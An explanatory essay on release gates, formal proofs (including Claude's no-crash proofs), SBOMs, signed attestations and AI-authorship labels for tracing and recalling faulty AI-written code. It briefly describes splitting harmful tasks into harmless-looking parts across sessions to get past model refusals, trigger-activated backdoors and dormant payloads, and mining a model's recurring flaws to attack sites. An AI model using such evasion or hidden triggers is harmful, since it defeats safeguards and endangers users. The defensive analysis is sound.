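# Provenance, monitoring and recall of AI-written code and designs after release

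## What can a release gate check, and what does it miss?

Provenance, monitoring and recall are measures people can take after an AI-written program or design has gone into use. Provenance is the record of who or what made a thing, from what and how. Monitoring means watching it in use for signs of a fault, and recall is the effort to revoke, patch or replace the copies people already have. Carmakers and drug companies have long done all three for physical products. The practice is newer for the output of AI systems, and the copies are easier to make and harder to count.

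These measures apply to artifacts, meaning code, designs or files that an AI system produces and that others can copy and use. Before releasing an artifact, its maker may require it to pass a release gate, which is a check by proof, test or review. Some harmful artifacts will pass, and the expected harm from them is the remaining risk. The size of that risk depends on what a gate can check.

### The parts of a safety guarantee

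The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a very demanding design for such a gate, with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the outside world. A safety specification states, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

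The strongest certificate is a formal proof that covers every possible input. If nobody can find one, the authors accept an upper bound on the probability of a violation, P(violation | world model) ≤ δ, where δ reflects how much risk society will tolerate. The weakest certificate they accept is an estimate of that bound that converges as the verifier gets more computing power.

The framework applies to an AI system's output as well as to the system itself. For a program, the specification might state what the program should do and which attacks it must resist. For a molecule from automated medical research, it might limit the molecule's ability to cause disease. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees of this kind because testing, which can reveal faults but can also miss them, gives no comparable assurance. They note that testers evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around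 its safety precautions within a day of its release.

Under their definition, the world model should cover all future effects that bear on the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. This condition is hard to meet for artifacts. When an AI agent asks a bank to transfer money, the bank can see the amount, payee and account, and it can refuse or hold the transfer. Any harm follows directly from that one act. By contrast, reviewers of an artifact have only the file, and its effects on people depend on who installs it, alongside what other software, with which settings and in which year.

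Supporters of the framework have proposed that an AI controller's verification expire after a limited period, and that the controller be shut down or moved to a safe mode if nobody has verified it again by then. That works for a controller whose operator can switch it off, but not for a copied file, which keeps running.

In an invented example, a company asks an AI system for a library (reusable code that other programs call) to handle file uploads. The library stores each file under a number and returns it to any request that carries the number. The company's release gate is a correct, machine-checked proof that the library never reads or writes memory outside its bounds, whatever a user uploads. Eventually 50,000 applications contain a copy, some through a package manager and others because a developer pasted in the source. Many of these applications keep strangers' files on the same server,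 so a user can open another person's file, such as a tax return, by changing the number in a web address from 1041 to 1042.

### How a fault gets through

The upload library passed the gate because the gate covered memory errors, which the library doesn't have, and nobody had written down the rule that only a file's owner may read it. This is a logic bug, a fault in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that such bugs are harder than usual to discover and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. In this case, the server processes the request for file 1042 normally and logs no error.

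A release gate can also miss harm to people who had no part in writing the specification, such as those whose tax returns leak. In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) imagine a program that Alice and Bob both call safe because neither notices any effect, while it harms Eve.

A specification can rule out the right harm and still fail to prevent it if the world model is wrong about where the artifact will run. Suppose the company had specified the ownership rule, but the model assumed that each customer has a separate server. The proof would succeed, because under that assumption there are no strangers' files to read. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how errors in the model accumulate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in the real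 world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand per day, this lower bound is about 69% after ten years. The formula leaves out the effect of copying, because installations of the same library do not fail independently. If the model omits shared servers, every application that runs the library on one has the leak from its first day.

Some guarantees limit the probability of failure without ruling it out. Suppose a verifier guarantees that the chance of a violation is at most one in a million per installation per day. At that limit, a single installation would fail about once every 2,700 years on average, but there would be a failure somewhere among 50,000 installations about every 20 days.

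The surroundings can also change after the check. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in. People then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, so the measured failure rate no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues advise designers to assume such shifts will happen, because the use of powerful AI will itself create situations nobody has met before. In the running example, a firm might use the upload library for years in an internal tool where all staff may see all files, and then open the tool to the public.

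Other faults appear only when someone combines artifacts or misuses a sound one. Franco and Gershenson cite a result by McCullough that two secure systems can form an insecure one when connected. They also cite experiments by Kothamasu and colleagues, in which language models refused 88.3% to 96.4% of harmful tasks presented whole. When the experimenters split the tasks into harmless-looking parts and used a separate session for each, the refusal rate fell to between 5.5% and 16.6%. Those figures measure refusals by models, but a gate that examines one artifact at a time has the same weakness. Checking the code alone also can't determine how people will use it. For example, a backup service and an extortionist can both use a library that encrypts files quickly.

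Finally, a harmful payload may lie dormant. Code can behave well until a certain date, or until it receives an input that only its author knows, and testers who never supply the trigger will see nothing wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues point to work on backdoors in AI models that are cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger. A proof over all inputs does better here than any amount of testing, provided that the specification forbids what the payload does. (A dormant payload can also outlast a staged rollout, in which a small share of users get a release first.)

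### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

A large verification project from October 2026 shows the limits of a real guarantee. Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They did so because, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in most software, while formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets a specification, has historically taken experts years.

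The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source code. A fuzzer feeds generated inputs to a small test program, known as an entry point, and checks whether it crashes. It can try only a sample of the possible inputs, so Claude's job was to prove a statement about all of them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the statement was that for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a condition that the programmers wrote into the code and that must hold).

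Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the Rocq proof assistant checked them. The kernel is a small core program that accepts or rejects each proof, so it should reject any in which Claude made a mistake or invented something. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) had argued for AI-written proofs on this basis in *Prediction*. He wrote that it does not matter if the model produces nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

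The Russian-language news site OpenNET (2026), in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Proof was therefore a far better gate against crashes than fuzzing.

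Each theorem covers only a single-threaded program with all its code in one file, compiled for RISC-V processors and running on a model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. The theorems do not cover multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared code at run time) or misbehaving hardware, as OpenNET notes. They also do not cover any part of a library that no entry point calls. A build for another processor is a different program and needs its own proof, and most deployed software does not run on RISC-V. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof about one whole program for x86 processors, which are far more common, and says that they are notably harder to model. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the theorem applies to the patched version, but users may still have the old one.

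EconoTimes adds that the guarantee does not rule out other bugs in the libraries. The upload library could pass this gate while handing file 1042 to the wrong person, because that counts as a normal exit.

A smaller result from the same project indicates how far a specification can drift from what it describes. Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that it matched the semantics of CPython, the standard interpreter. OpenNET reports that the two agreed on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs. They differed on the other 850 or so, all of them known edge cases.

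A proof can also depend on software that has faults. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib, which revealed a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, another proof assistant. The proof had assumed that the runtime was correct. Gunton, writing on the Ethereum Foundation's zkEVM site, reviewed a formal verification of the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a computation ran correctly. The verification had established strong security properties for certain parts, but it had known limits and further gaps that were discovered only later.

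### Rice's theorem

Better specifications and models would close many of these gaps. Rice's theorem partly answers whether any gate could close all of them. A property of programs is behavioural if any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it, and trivial if every program has it or none does. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behavioural property. "Does something dangerous" is such a property if danger depends only on what programs compute, and some programs are dangerous while others are not.

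Franco and Gershenson illustrate the difficulty with an agent built from a harmless program p and a dangerous program q. The agent runs p on some input and, if p finishes, runs q, so it is dangerous exactly when p finishes. A gate that could always recognise a dangerous agent could therefore always tell whether a program will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

No gate for arbitrary programs can always reach a verdict, block every dangerous program and let every safe one through. Designers usually give up the last of these, for example by having the gate reject any program that arrives without a valid proof. Such a gate is sound, meaning that nothing it accepts can violate the specification under the model, but it also rejects some harmless programs. Designers can also accept only restricted programs, such as those in a language without unlimited loops,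 where every program finishes and many questions become decidable.

Real computers are also finite, and Franco and Gershenson grant that limits on context, values and running time make the safety question decidable. But they show that it is still PSPACE-complete, so no known method for solving it stays fast as the problem grows. This is a worst-case result, and a sound gate can refuse any case it cannot settle in time.

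Rice's theorem therefore accounts for less of the remaining risk than one might expect. It had nothing to do with the upload fault, because a person or a model could have stated and proved that only the owner can read a file in that one library, but nobody asked for this. The theorem matters more because it means a sound gate must reject some correct programs, which gives a company that wants to ship its software an obvious motive to let unproved programs through.

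### How far the guarantees reach

People who work on verification disagree about how much of real-world safety a specification can capture. In *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, the software research firm Galois takes the hopeful view that if AI can automate proof, security may no longer depend on a race to patch the next vulnerability. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*. AI agents at Google DeepMind proved properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal that go well beyond the absence of crashes. One is forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals today's keys still cannot read yesterday's messages. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but they rest on about 26,000 lines of unproved specifications and machine description, and a mistake there could invalidate the result.

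Doubters worry about those 26,000 lines. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome AI-written proofs as a way of finding bugs, but say that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to say which properties of which program they have verified instead of speaking of "formally verified software". The CompCert compiler and the seL4 operating-system kernel, both verified, still had bugs after extensive peer review. Keles expects proof to work well for low-level software, such as a database engine, and badly for user-facing software, where no formula defines what is correct. Access to uploaded files falls between the two, because the rule is easy to state for one application but who counts as an owner differs between applications.

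The dispute is sharper when the system includes people. Critics of guaranteed-safe AI ask how anyone could model human psychology cautiously enough to be trustworthy and still prove something useful. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can list a set of possible behaviours without predicting which will occur, and the system must then be safe under every one. They add that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

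The first reply works well for the upload library. "Any user may send any request" is a usable worst-case model of people, and trying to prove the ownership rule under it would have exposed the fault. The reply is much weaker for an artifact that does harm by affecting minds or bodies, because a worst case that broad may rule out every such artifact. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves observe that a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on facts about human cells. On the second reply, an explicit assumption is easier to check but can still be false, and the maker of a library that anyone may copy has little way of knowing where it will run.

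The framework's own supporters want monitoring at run time to detect when the world no longer matches the model. At least one critic has replied that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless, but the guarantee is always relative to a model, so someone has to check whether the model still holds.

### Five steps after the gate

In the upload case, a response has five steps:

1. Find the copies. Someone has to work out which applications contain the library, including those whose developers pasted in the source and perhaps renamed it.
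2. Find their origin. If the same AI system wrote other libraries from similar requests, they may have the same fault.
3. Limit exposure. A release that reaches 500 applications before it reaches 50,000 can do less damage in the meantime.
4. Notice harm. Nothing crashes, so someone has to recognise that a series of ordinary requests is a leak.
5. Reach the copies. A corrected version helps only where somebody installs it, and some of the applications no longer have anyone looking after them.

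Together these steps determine the recovered share, the fraction of the remaining risk that measures after release prevent. They do not happen in the order listed. The maker has to limit exposure before anyone suspects a fault, and a list of components or a record of origin is most useful if it exists before the first leaked tax return is discovered.

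## Does a list of components show where a fault has spread?

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, with their versions and suppliers. If all 50,000 applications had accurate SBOMs, their owners could search them for the upload library by name. This can work well for libraries that developers install through a package manager, but it hardly works for code that a developer pasted into a file or that an AI system wrote there, because such code has no entry in the list.

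### What an SBOM records

An SBOM begins with information about itself, such as its format and the tool that produced it, and then has an entry for each component. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) has published a minimum set of fields. The table fills in these fields for TaxDesk, an invented tax application that uses the upload library, here called shelf-upload.

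| Field | Invented entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Shelf Software | Whom to ask about a fault |
| Component name | shelf-upload | What to search for |
| Version | 2.3.1 | Whether this copy has the fault |
| Unique identifier | pkg:pypi/shelf-upload@2.3.1 | Matching against databases |
| Relationship | TaxDesk 5.0 depends on shelf-upload | How the component got in |
| Author of the list | TaxDesk's build team | Who vouches for the entry |
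| Timestamp | 3 November 2026, 09:12 | How old the information is |

Many SBOMs also give each component's licence and a checksum, a short code computed from a file that lets people tell whether two copies are identical.

The identifier in the table is a package URL, which combines the package's source (here PyPI, the main repository for Python packages), name and version. *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (Rosso, Jaffar and colleagues, 2026) explains that tools can generate package URLs automatically, but only for software that comes from a package manager. The older alternative, Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), also covers hardware and operating systems, but it relies on an official dictionary whose maintainers choose the names by hand.

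Component lists use two main formats. The Linux Foundation proposed SPDX in 2011, originally to help developers check that software licences were compatible. OWASP, a foundation for software security, started CycloneDX in 2017. Both can now hold much the same security information, but they require very little of it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, note that CycloneDX has only two mandatory fields, both of which describe the file itself. A valid CycloneDX file can therefore omit everything the owner of TaxDesk would need.

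SPDX also has profiles for AI models and datasets, and CycloneDX has a machine-learning bill of materials. *TAIBOM* (2025) describes how the idea of an AI bill of materials grew out of the SBOM. These extensions are useful when a model runs inside a product. But if a developer used a model to write the upload code and shipped only the code, the model is not part of the product and would not normally appear in the list.

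### From an advisory to the affected products

Suppose a researcher discovers that shelf-upload gives people's files to strangers. The response would then go roughly as follows:

1. The maintainer fixes the fault in version 2.3.2 and publishes an advisory that names the library and all earlier versions. A vulnerability database gives the fault an identifier and links it to those versions.
2. The owner of TaxDesk runs a scanner over the SBOMs of all its products. The scanner looks up each component in the database and reports any matches.
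3. For each match, someone works out whether the fault affects the product, and publishes the answer in a format known as VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange). The possible answers are affected, not affected, fixed and under investigation.

A product can contain the library without being affected, for example if it uses the library only to receive files and never to return them. Its customers can then ignore the match. The internal tool in the earlier example would also count as not affected until the firm opened it to the public.

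VEX only communicates the result of an analysis. As Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2026) point out in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, somebody still has to do the analysis.

This process has not worked smoothly in emergencies. In December 2025, a flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites, exposed many sites to remote attack. According to *Software Dark Matter* (Reddypalle, Roellke and Torres-Arias, 2026), the industry still had no established automated way to check whether a project contained a given open-source component. People had struggled with the same problem four years earlier, after the discovery of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a Java logging library.

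### Are the lists complete?

Two large studies seem to disagree about this. Wang and colleagues ran six SBOM tools on 3,287 popular GitHub repositories in C/C++, Java and Python. On average, a pair of tools agreed on only 8% to 13% of packages, depending on the language. A year later, with newer versions of the tools, agreement was 7% to 9%. A tool's new version agreed with its old one on only about half the packages.

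Wang and colleagues also identified by hand the packages that 100 Python repositories used, because low agreement between tools does not show which tool is right. The best tool found 58.5% of these packages, and it produced a usable list for only 36 of the 100 repositories.

By contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that two tools, Syft and Trivy, agreed perfectly and listed every package correctly in a study of 2,414 repositories in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP. The main difference from the other study is that Zhou and colleagues gave the tools lock files, in which a package manager records the exact version of everything it installs, including packages that other packages need. Without a lock file, a tool may have only a project file, which lists the direct dependencies and often gives a range of acceptable versions. The project file for gym, a Python library from OpenAI, listed 15 packages,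 of which the tools detected five. After the researchers generated a lock file, both tools found 32.

Lock files clearly help, but Zhou and colleagues used them both as the input and as the correct answer. The perfect score therefore shows that the tools can read a lock file accurately, but it doesn't show what the lock file leaves out. Also, only 741 of the 2,414 repositories (31%) had a lock file alongside the project file. Among projects without one, the researchers could generate it automatically for 96% of the Rust projects but only 19% of the Python projects.

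SBOMs that suppliers release have gaps too. Xiao, Kirat and colleagues examined 25,882 SBOMs for Java software and found that 7,907 did not list all direct dependencies. About 5% of the missing dependencies were vulnerable.

Reddypalle and colleagues compared the files present in software with those its metadata accounts for. One of their cases was Jenkins, a server that many companies use to build and release software. They searched its plugins for 20 families of widely exploited libraries and found 648 vulnerable copies. For 54.6% of these, an SBOM-based scanner would have had no entry or a misleading one. In some plugins, the metadata listed a safe version of a library, but the file inside was a vulnerable one. This is arguably worse than a missing entry, because the owner has what looks like evidence of safety.

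### What scanners miss, and what they wrongly flag

Even a complete list may not reveal every vulnerable component if the scanner skips some entries. Rosso and colleagues tested seven scanners on 16 SBOMs they wrote to include awkward but realistic cases. All seven could find a vulnerable component from its package URL, although two needed the version in a separate, optional field. When the component had only a CPE identifier, only Dependency-Track reported the vulnerability. Another scanner warned that it had not checked the component, and the other five gave no adequate warning, so their output looked the same to the user as a clean result. Some scanners displayed the component without having checked it.

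Dependency-Track was also the only scanner that used a VEX statement to remove an alert that no longer applied. Rosso and colleagues chose their cases to provoke failures, so the results don't show how often scanners fail on ordinary SBOMs. Some suppliers have since updated their scanners.

Lists of components can also lead to false alarms. Zhou and colleagues fed their lists to two scanners and checked the alerts for 16 repositories by hand. Of 113 reported vulnerabilities, they could confirm only nine, so 92% were false alarms. Usually the project contained the vulnerable version of a library but never ran the vulnerable part. In one Ruby project, for example, the scanners flagged ten vulnerabilities in a large library called activesupport. Nearly all concerned attacks over the web, and the project never loaded the affected modules.

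The researchers then kept only the alerts where the project used the vulnerable function. This cut the number from 113 to 42 without losing any of the nine confirmed vulnerabilities. An automated version of the filter cut 121 alerts to 31 across 12 Go projects. Go's vulnerability database lists the affected functions in machine-readable form. Most advisories for other languages mention them only in prose, if at all, which makes the filter hard to automate.

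Sixteen repositories is a small sample, and a manual check can miss an indirect route to the vulnerable code. But even if the true share of false alarms is well below 92%, developers who have dismissed a dozen may well dismiss a real alarm too.

Filtering would help only partly with shelf-upload. It could remove applications that never call the function that returns files. Some of the remaining applications will have their own ownership check before the call, and others won't. A filter based only on which functions an application calls can't separate these two groups, so someone would have to read the code or test the application.

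### Who has an SBOM, and does it speed up the response?

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, surveyed organisations about SBOMs in late 2025 and received 334 responses. Its *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026) reports that 78% had started to adopt them, but 44% were still piloting them or making limited use of them, and only 9% had a mature, fully automated system. These figures probably overstate adoption among organisations as a whole, because about 65% of respondents were large enterprises and more than 80% were companies directly affected by an EU law that will make SBOMs compulsory for many products.

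Buyers rarely get SBOMs with the software they purchase. When ENISA asked organisations how often manufacturers supplied one with off-the-shelf products, 39% answered "never", another 39% "rarely", and 2% "always". *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (2025) reports that very few open-source projects publish an SBOM.

Two thirds of ENISA's respondents also saw a moderate or significant gap between the SBOMs their organisation generated and the use it made of them, and only 7% had closed the gap entirely. Of the respondents, 76% rated supplier statements about vulnerability status or exploitability, which is the information VEX carries, as important or critical.

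There seems to be no direct evidence that organisations with SBOMs respond faster to a fault, though the claim is common. Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026) write in *Poking Around in the Dark* that comparing an SBOM with a vulnerability database significantly accelerates mitigation, but they did not measure response times. A literature review, *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), lists many papers that recommend SBOMs for managing vulnerabilities but do not detail how to do it. ENISA asked organisations for their opinions on the value of SBOMs, but did not compare the response times of organisations with and without them.

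I expect an accurate list to save time, since searching it is quicker than asking every team what it uses. It is unclear how much time it saves, and finding the component is only part of the delay in fixing a fault. Log4Shell had a patch within 16 days, yet a US government review board warned that the vulnerability could persist for a decade or longer.

### Code without a name

In the cases so far, the faulty code had a name that someone could have listed. Reichmann and colleagues ran five SBOM generators on small projects in six languages, and one of their tests covered code without a listed name. They copied the source file of a known component into another project, as a developer does when pasting in code. None of the five tools detected the copied code in any language.

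The generators rely heavily on files that package managers leave behind, and pasting code creates no such file. Only one of the five, cdxgen, could scan source code for dependencies, and only when the user switched this on. Even then, it looked for statements that load other code, and a pasted function may not need any. The researchers tested well-known open-source tools at their default settings, so a specialised product might do better. Copied code is fairly common. Reichmann and colleagues cite an industry study of 211 million lines of code on GitHub that classed 12.3% of lines in 2024 as copy-pasted.

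Whether pasted code belongs in an SBOM is not settled. Germany's cybersecurity agency counts only an executable file or an archive as a component, while the NTIA counts units of software that suppliers or authors define. Reichmann and colleagues propose a broader definition that covers any part from outside the project that the product runs or ships as executable code, which would include pasted code. Code from an AI system is a harder case because it may have no supplier in the usual sense, no version number and no original elsewhere.

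Suppose first that all 50,000 applications with the upload fault install shelf-upload through a package manager. One advisory covers every copy, and any owner with an accurate SBOM can find the library within minutes. But if every owner had an SBOM from the best tool in the Python test by Wang and colleagues, and its 58.5% success rate held here, about 29,000 would find the library and 21,000 would not. With lock files, nearly all of them could find it, so better tools and habits can fix these failures.

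Now suppose nobody publishes a library. Instead, 50,000 developers each ask the same AI system for a way to upload files, and each time it writes about 80 lines directly into the project, without an ownership check. TaxDesk's SBOM correctly lists its web framework and database driver, but has no entry for those 80 lines. When someone discovers the leak, TaxDesk's owner fixes it and perhaps publishes an advisory naming TaxDesk. The other 49,999 owners could search their SBOMs for TaxDesk and find nothing, even if every list were complete by current standards.

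One could search for the code itself instead of its name. Researchers are working on ways to detect copied code, and these may find a pasted function that has changed little. But an AI system can write the same function with different variable names, structure or even programming language each time. A search also covers only source code the searcher is allowed to read, which excludes most private projects.

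Another option is to publish a description of the fault, with a test such as "log in as one user and request another user's file". The test doesn't depend on a component name or on how the AI system wrote the code. However, this only helps owners who hear about the warning and suspect that it applies to them.

Developers could also add generated code to an SBOM by hand, since both formats accept components without an identifier. But four of the seven scanners that Rosso and colleagues tested ignored such a component without an explicit warning. A useful entry would also have to identify the AI system that wrote the code, and a developer who kept no record at the time may be unable to do so later.

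## Do labels and signed records show which model wrote the code?

The 50,000 developers who each got about 80 lines of upload code from the same AI system have no component name to search for. But if that system tends to leave out the ownership check, anyone who knows which model wrote which code can use one discovered leak to identify other code to inspect, since it may have the same flaw.

In Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, Hanqing Zhao, a researcher who tracks vulnerabilities in AI-written code, argues that the same bugs appear in different projects because millions of developers use the same models. Someone who finds one pattern can therefore scan thousands of repositories for it. Zhao adds that attackers can do the same, and they need to find each bug only once.

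### How often does a model repeat a flaw?

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, measured this repetition. They had six models write web applications and scanned the code with CodeQL and Semgrep. They linked each finding to a feature that a visitor can see, such as logging in or uploading a file, and made a table for each model showing which flaws tend to come with which features. They then used the tables to predict flaws in applications that the same models had written from other prompts.

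At least one predicted flaw was correct for 69.4% of the new applications when checked against CodeQL, compared with 10.1% for the same number of random guesses. With Semgrep, the figures were 72.5% and 20.3%. The tables still worked fairly well on a category of application, such as online shops, that the researchers had left out when building them. About 20 applications were enough to build a useful table.

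The experiment also indicates how much knowing the model helps. When the researchers deliberately used another model's table, the share of flaws they predicted under Semgrep fell by 16.4 percentage points on average, to about three quarters of the share predicted with the right table. Many flaws are evidently common to several models, so a search limited to one model's code would miss some of them.

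These results are scanner findings, not proven attacks, although a manual check confirmed that 82% of CodeQL's findings and 74% of Semgrep's were insecure code. Automated tools tend to miss logic bugs, so the study is only indirect evidence that a model would repeat the upload fault.

Kordonsky and colleagues designed their method as an attack that needs no access to the victim's source code. An attacker who knows or can guess the model generates some applications with it, builds a table from them and tries the most likely flaws on live websites. This gives attackers an advantage over people running a recall, because an attacker may need only a few vulnerable sites and a recall has to find as many as possible.

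### Labels on commits

Most developers manage their code with Git, which stores each change as a commit with an author, a date and a message. Some commits include a declared label, a statement that an AI tool took part. The label may be a trailer, a line at the end of the message such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude". Some agents also have their own accounts, which appear as the author of the commit.

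According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, contributors should add an "Assisted-by" trailer with the tool's name and the model version. Agents may not add the "Signed-off-by" trailer, because only a human can legally certify that they have the right to submit the code.

Labels are useful in a recall. Suppose an AI company warns that one version of its model often leaves out ownership checks. The owner of TaxDesk can search years of Git history for commits labelled with that version in seconds, even if the code is private. TaxDesk's customers can't, because they receive the finished program without its history.

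Git doesn't check whether a label is true, so *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of AI agents' role in security fixes, treats labelled commits only as candidates for AI authorship. Some tools, such as Claude, also share a name with people. Many projects contain an instruction file for agents, often called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, but this shows only that someone prepared the project for an agent, not which lines the agent wrote.

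### What a signed attestation proves

A signed attestation is much harder to forge than a label, but it usually doesn't show which model wrote the code. Three open-source projects provide the common building blocks for attestations. In-toto defines a format for signed statements about software. SLSA defines what a statement about a build should contain and how well protected the build service should be. Sigstore lets developers sign statements without keeping a secret key for years.

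Suppose that Shelf Software publishes version 2.3.1 of shelf-upload with an attestation:

1. A hosted build service fetches the source code at a particular commit and builds the package from it.
2. The service computes a hash (a kind of checksum) of the package. It puts the hash in a statement along with the source repository, the commit, the build instructions and the identity of the service.
3. The build job proves its identity to Sigstore, which issues a certificate that is valid for only a few minutes. The job signs the statement and throws away the key.
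4. Sigstore enters the signature in a public log, where any later change would be detectable.
5. A developer downloads the package. The developer's software computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the statement. It then checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry, and confirms that the package came from the expected repository and build service.

These checks can detect when an attacker replaces the package on its way to users, or uses a maintainer's stolen password to upload one built on a laptop. Some package managers can also block a release with weaker provenance than earlier releases.

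But the attestation starts from the commit, so the build service would produce the same kind of statement whether a person typed the code, copied it from a website or got it from a model. SLSA also has requirements for source repositories, covering matters such as code review and who submitted a change, but a developer can submit a model's code from their own account.

An attestation is also not evidence that the code is safe. Shelf Software could validly sign both the faulty version 2.3.1 and the corrected version 2.3.2.

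A signed record can help in a recall because it reliably connects an installed package to an exact commit. If that commit has an accurate label, an investigator can trace the package to the model. The label is less reliable, because somebody can omit or falsify it without affecting the signature. An AI company could sign its own statement about the lines its model produced, which would make a false label harder to create but wouldn't stop anyone from leaving the label out.

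### How many commits have a label?

In *Who's Writing Open Source Code?*, the analyst firm RedMonk reports that fewer than 1% of about 24,000 commits to 15 important open-source projects in the first half of 2026 had an AI label. The firm treats this as a minimum, since it can't count AI-written code that people submitted as their own.

The share is higher in a broader sample. Across 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most widely used software packages, 4.13% of commits in the same six months had an explicit AI label. This figure includes commits with an agent as author, an AI co-author, an "Assisted-by" trailer that names an AI tool, or a label in a tool's own format. It leaves out merge commits and casual mentions of a tool in the message. The results differ mostly because RedMonk favoured projects written in C, while the larger sample has many projects that are smaller, newer or run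 by companies.

In those 5,682 repositories, the monthly share rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. The labels are very unevenly spread:

- Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for about 57% of them and GitHub Copilot for 28%.
- Ten repositories have 41% of the labelled commits for the year.
- About four in five of the repositories that were active during the year have none.

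Much of the increase came from Claude Code, whose co-author trailers rose from 97 in December 2025 to 2,037 in March 2026. New Claude models came out in February, so people may have used the tool more. The labelled share depends both on how much code AI writes and on which tools add labels by default, and their effects can't be separated using these figures.

Khosravani and Mockus (2026) ran a much larger census, covering more than 180 million repositories, for *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*. They combined several kinds of evidence, including agents' accounts, commit messages and configuration files, and counted 850,157 commits to which Claude Code had contributed by autumn 2025. Searching for Claude's own account as the author, the kind of evidence most adoption studies use, would have found only 28,154 of them (3.3%). Even the larger number is a minimum, because nobody knows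 how many commits have no trace.

Labels can also disappear without anyone intending to hide them. In their census, Khosravani and Mockus could attribute only 843 commits to OpenAI's Codex, although a separate census of pull requests, which are proposals to add changes to a project, found 814,522 from Codex, more than from any other agent. They explain that projects often accept Codex's work through a squash merge, which combines all the commits in a pull request into one and erases the agent's name.

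Other tools leave hardly any trace in commits. In the December 2024 data, 92,276 projects contained Copilot configuration files, but fewer than 0.5% of commits named Copilot. Its newer autonomous agent does sign its commits, and the 2025 data include more than 1.1 million of them. How often Copilot's work can be identified therefore depends on how developers use it.

### The Vibe Security Radar

Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab works backward from known vulnerabilities to the tools that introduced them. Its Vibe Security Radar starts with public advisories and looks for the commit that fixed each vulnerability. It then uses git blame, which shows the commit that last changed each line, to trace the faulty code to an earlier commit. If that earlier commit has the signature of one of about 40 AI tools, a language model checks whether it caused the vulnerability or only touched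 the same file.

This method works better when the fault is in an existing line than when a line is missing. If the fix for the upload fault only added an ownership check, an investigator would have no faulty line to trace with git blame and would have to work out from the surrounding code which commit should have included the check.

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* listed 78 vulnerabilities from May 2025 to 24 March 2026, compared with 74 in the university's news report. Of these, 43 were critical or high in severity. The team scanned 46,831 advisories but could trace a fix for only 24% of them.

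Zhao believes the true number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases across open source. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from projects like OpenClaw, an AI agent project. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that OpenClaw has more than 300 security advisories and relies heavily on AI-written code, but its authors have removed most traces of the tools, and the team could confirm only about 20 cases there. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* quotes Zhao warning that the confirmed cases are a lower bound and not a ratio. The team did not establish that humans wrote the code behind the other advisories.

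The radar's monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 35 in March, but the rise is hard to interpret because more labelling would increase the count even if the quality of AI-written code did not change. Claude Code's trailers in the 5,682 widely used repositories also increased about sixfold between those months. However, the two figures cover different projects, and people often discover vulnerabilities long after they are introduced.

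### Who benefits from a label?

Claude Code appears most often on the radar. According to Zhao, this is largely because it always leaves a signature, while Copilot's inline suggestions (code that appears as the developer types) leave none. If readers treat the count as a ranking, a company that labels its tool's work honestly will therefore look worse than one that doesn't.

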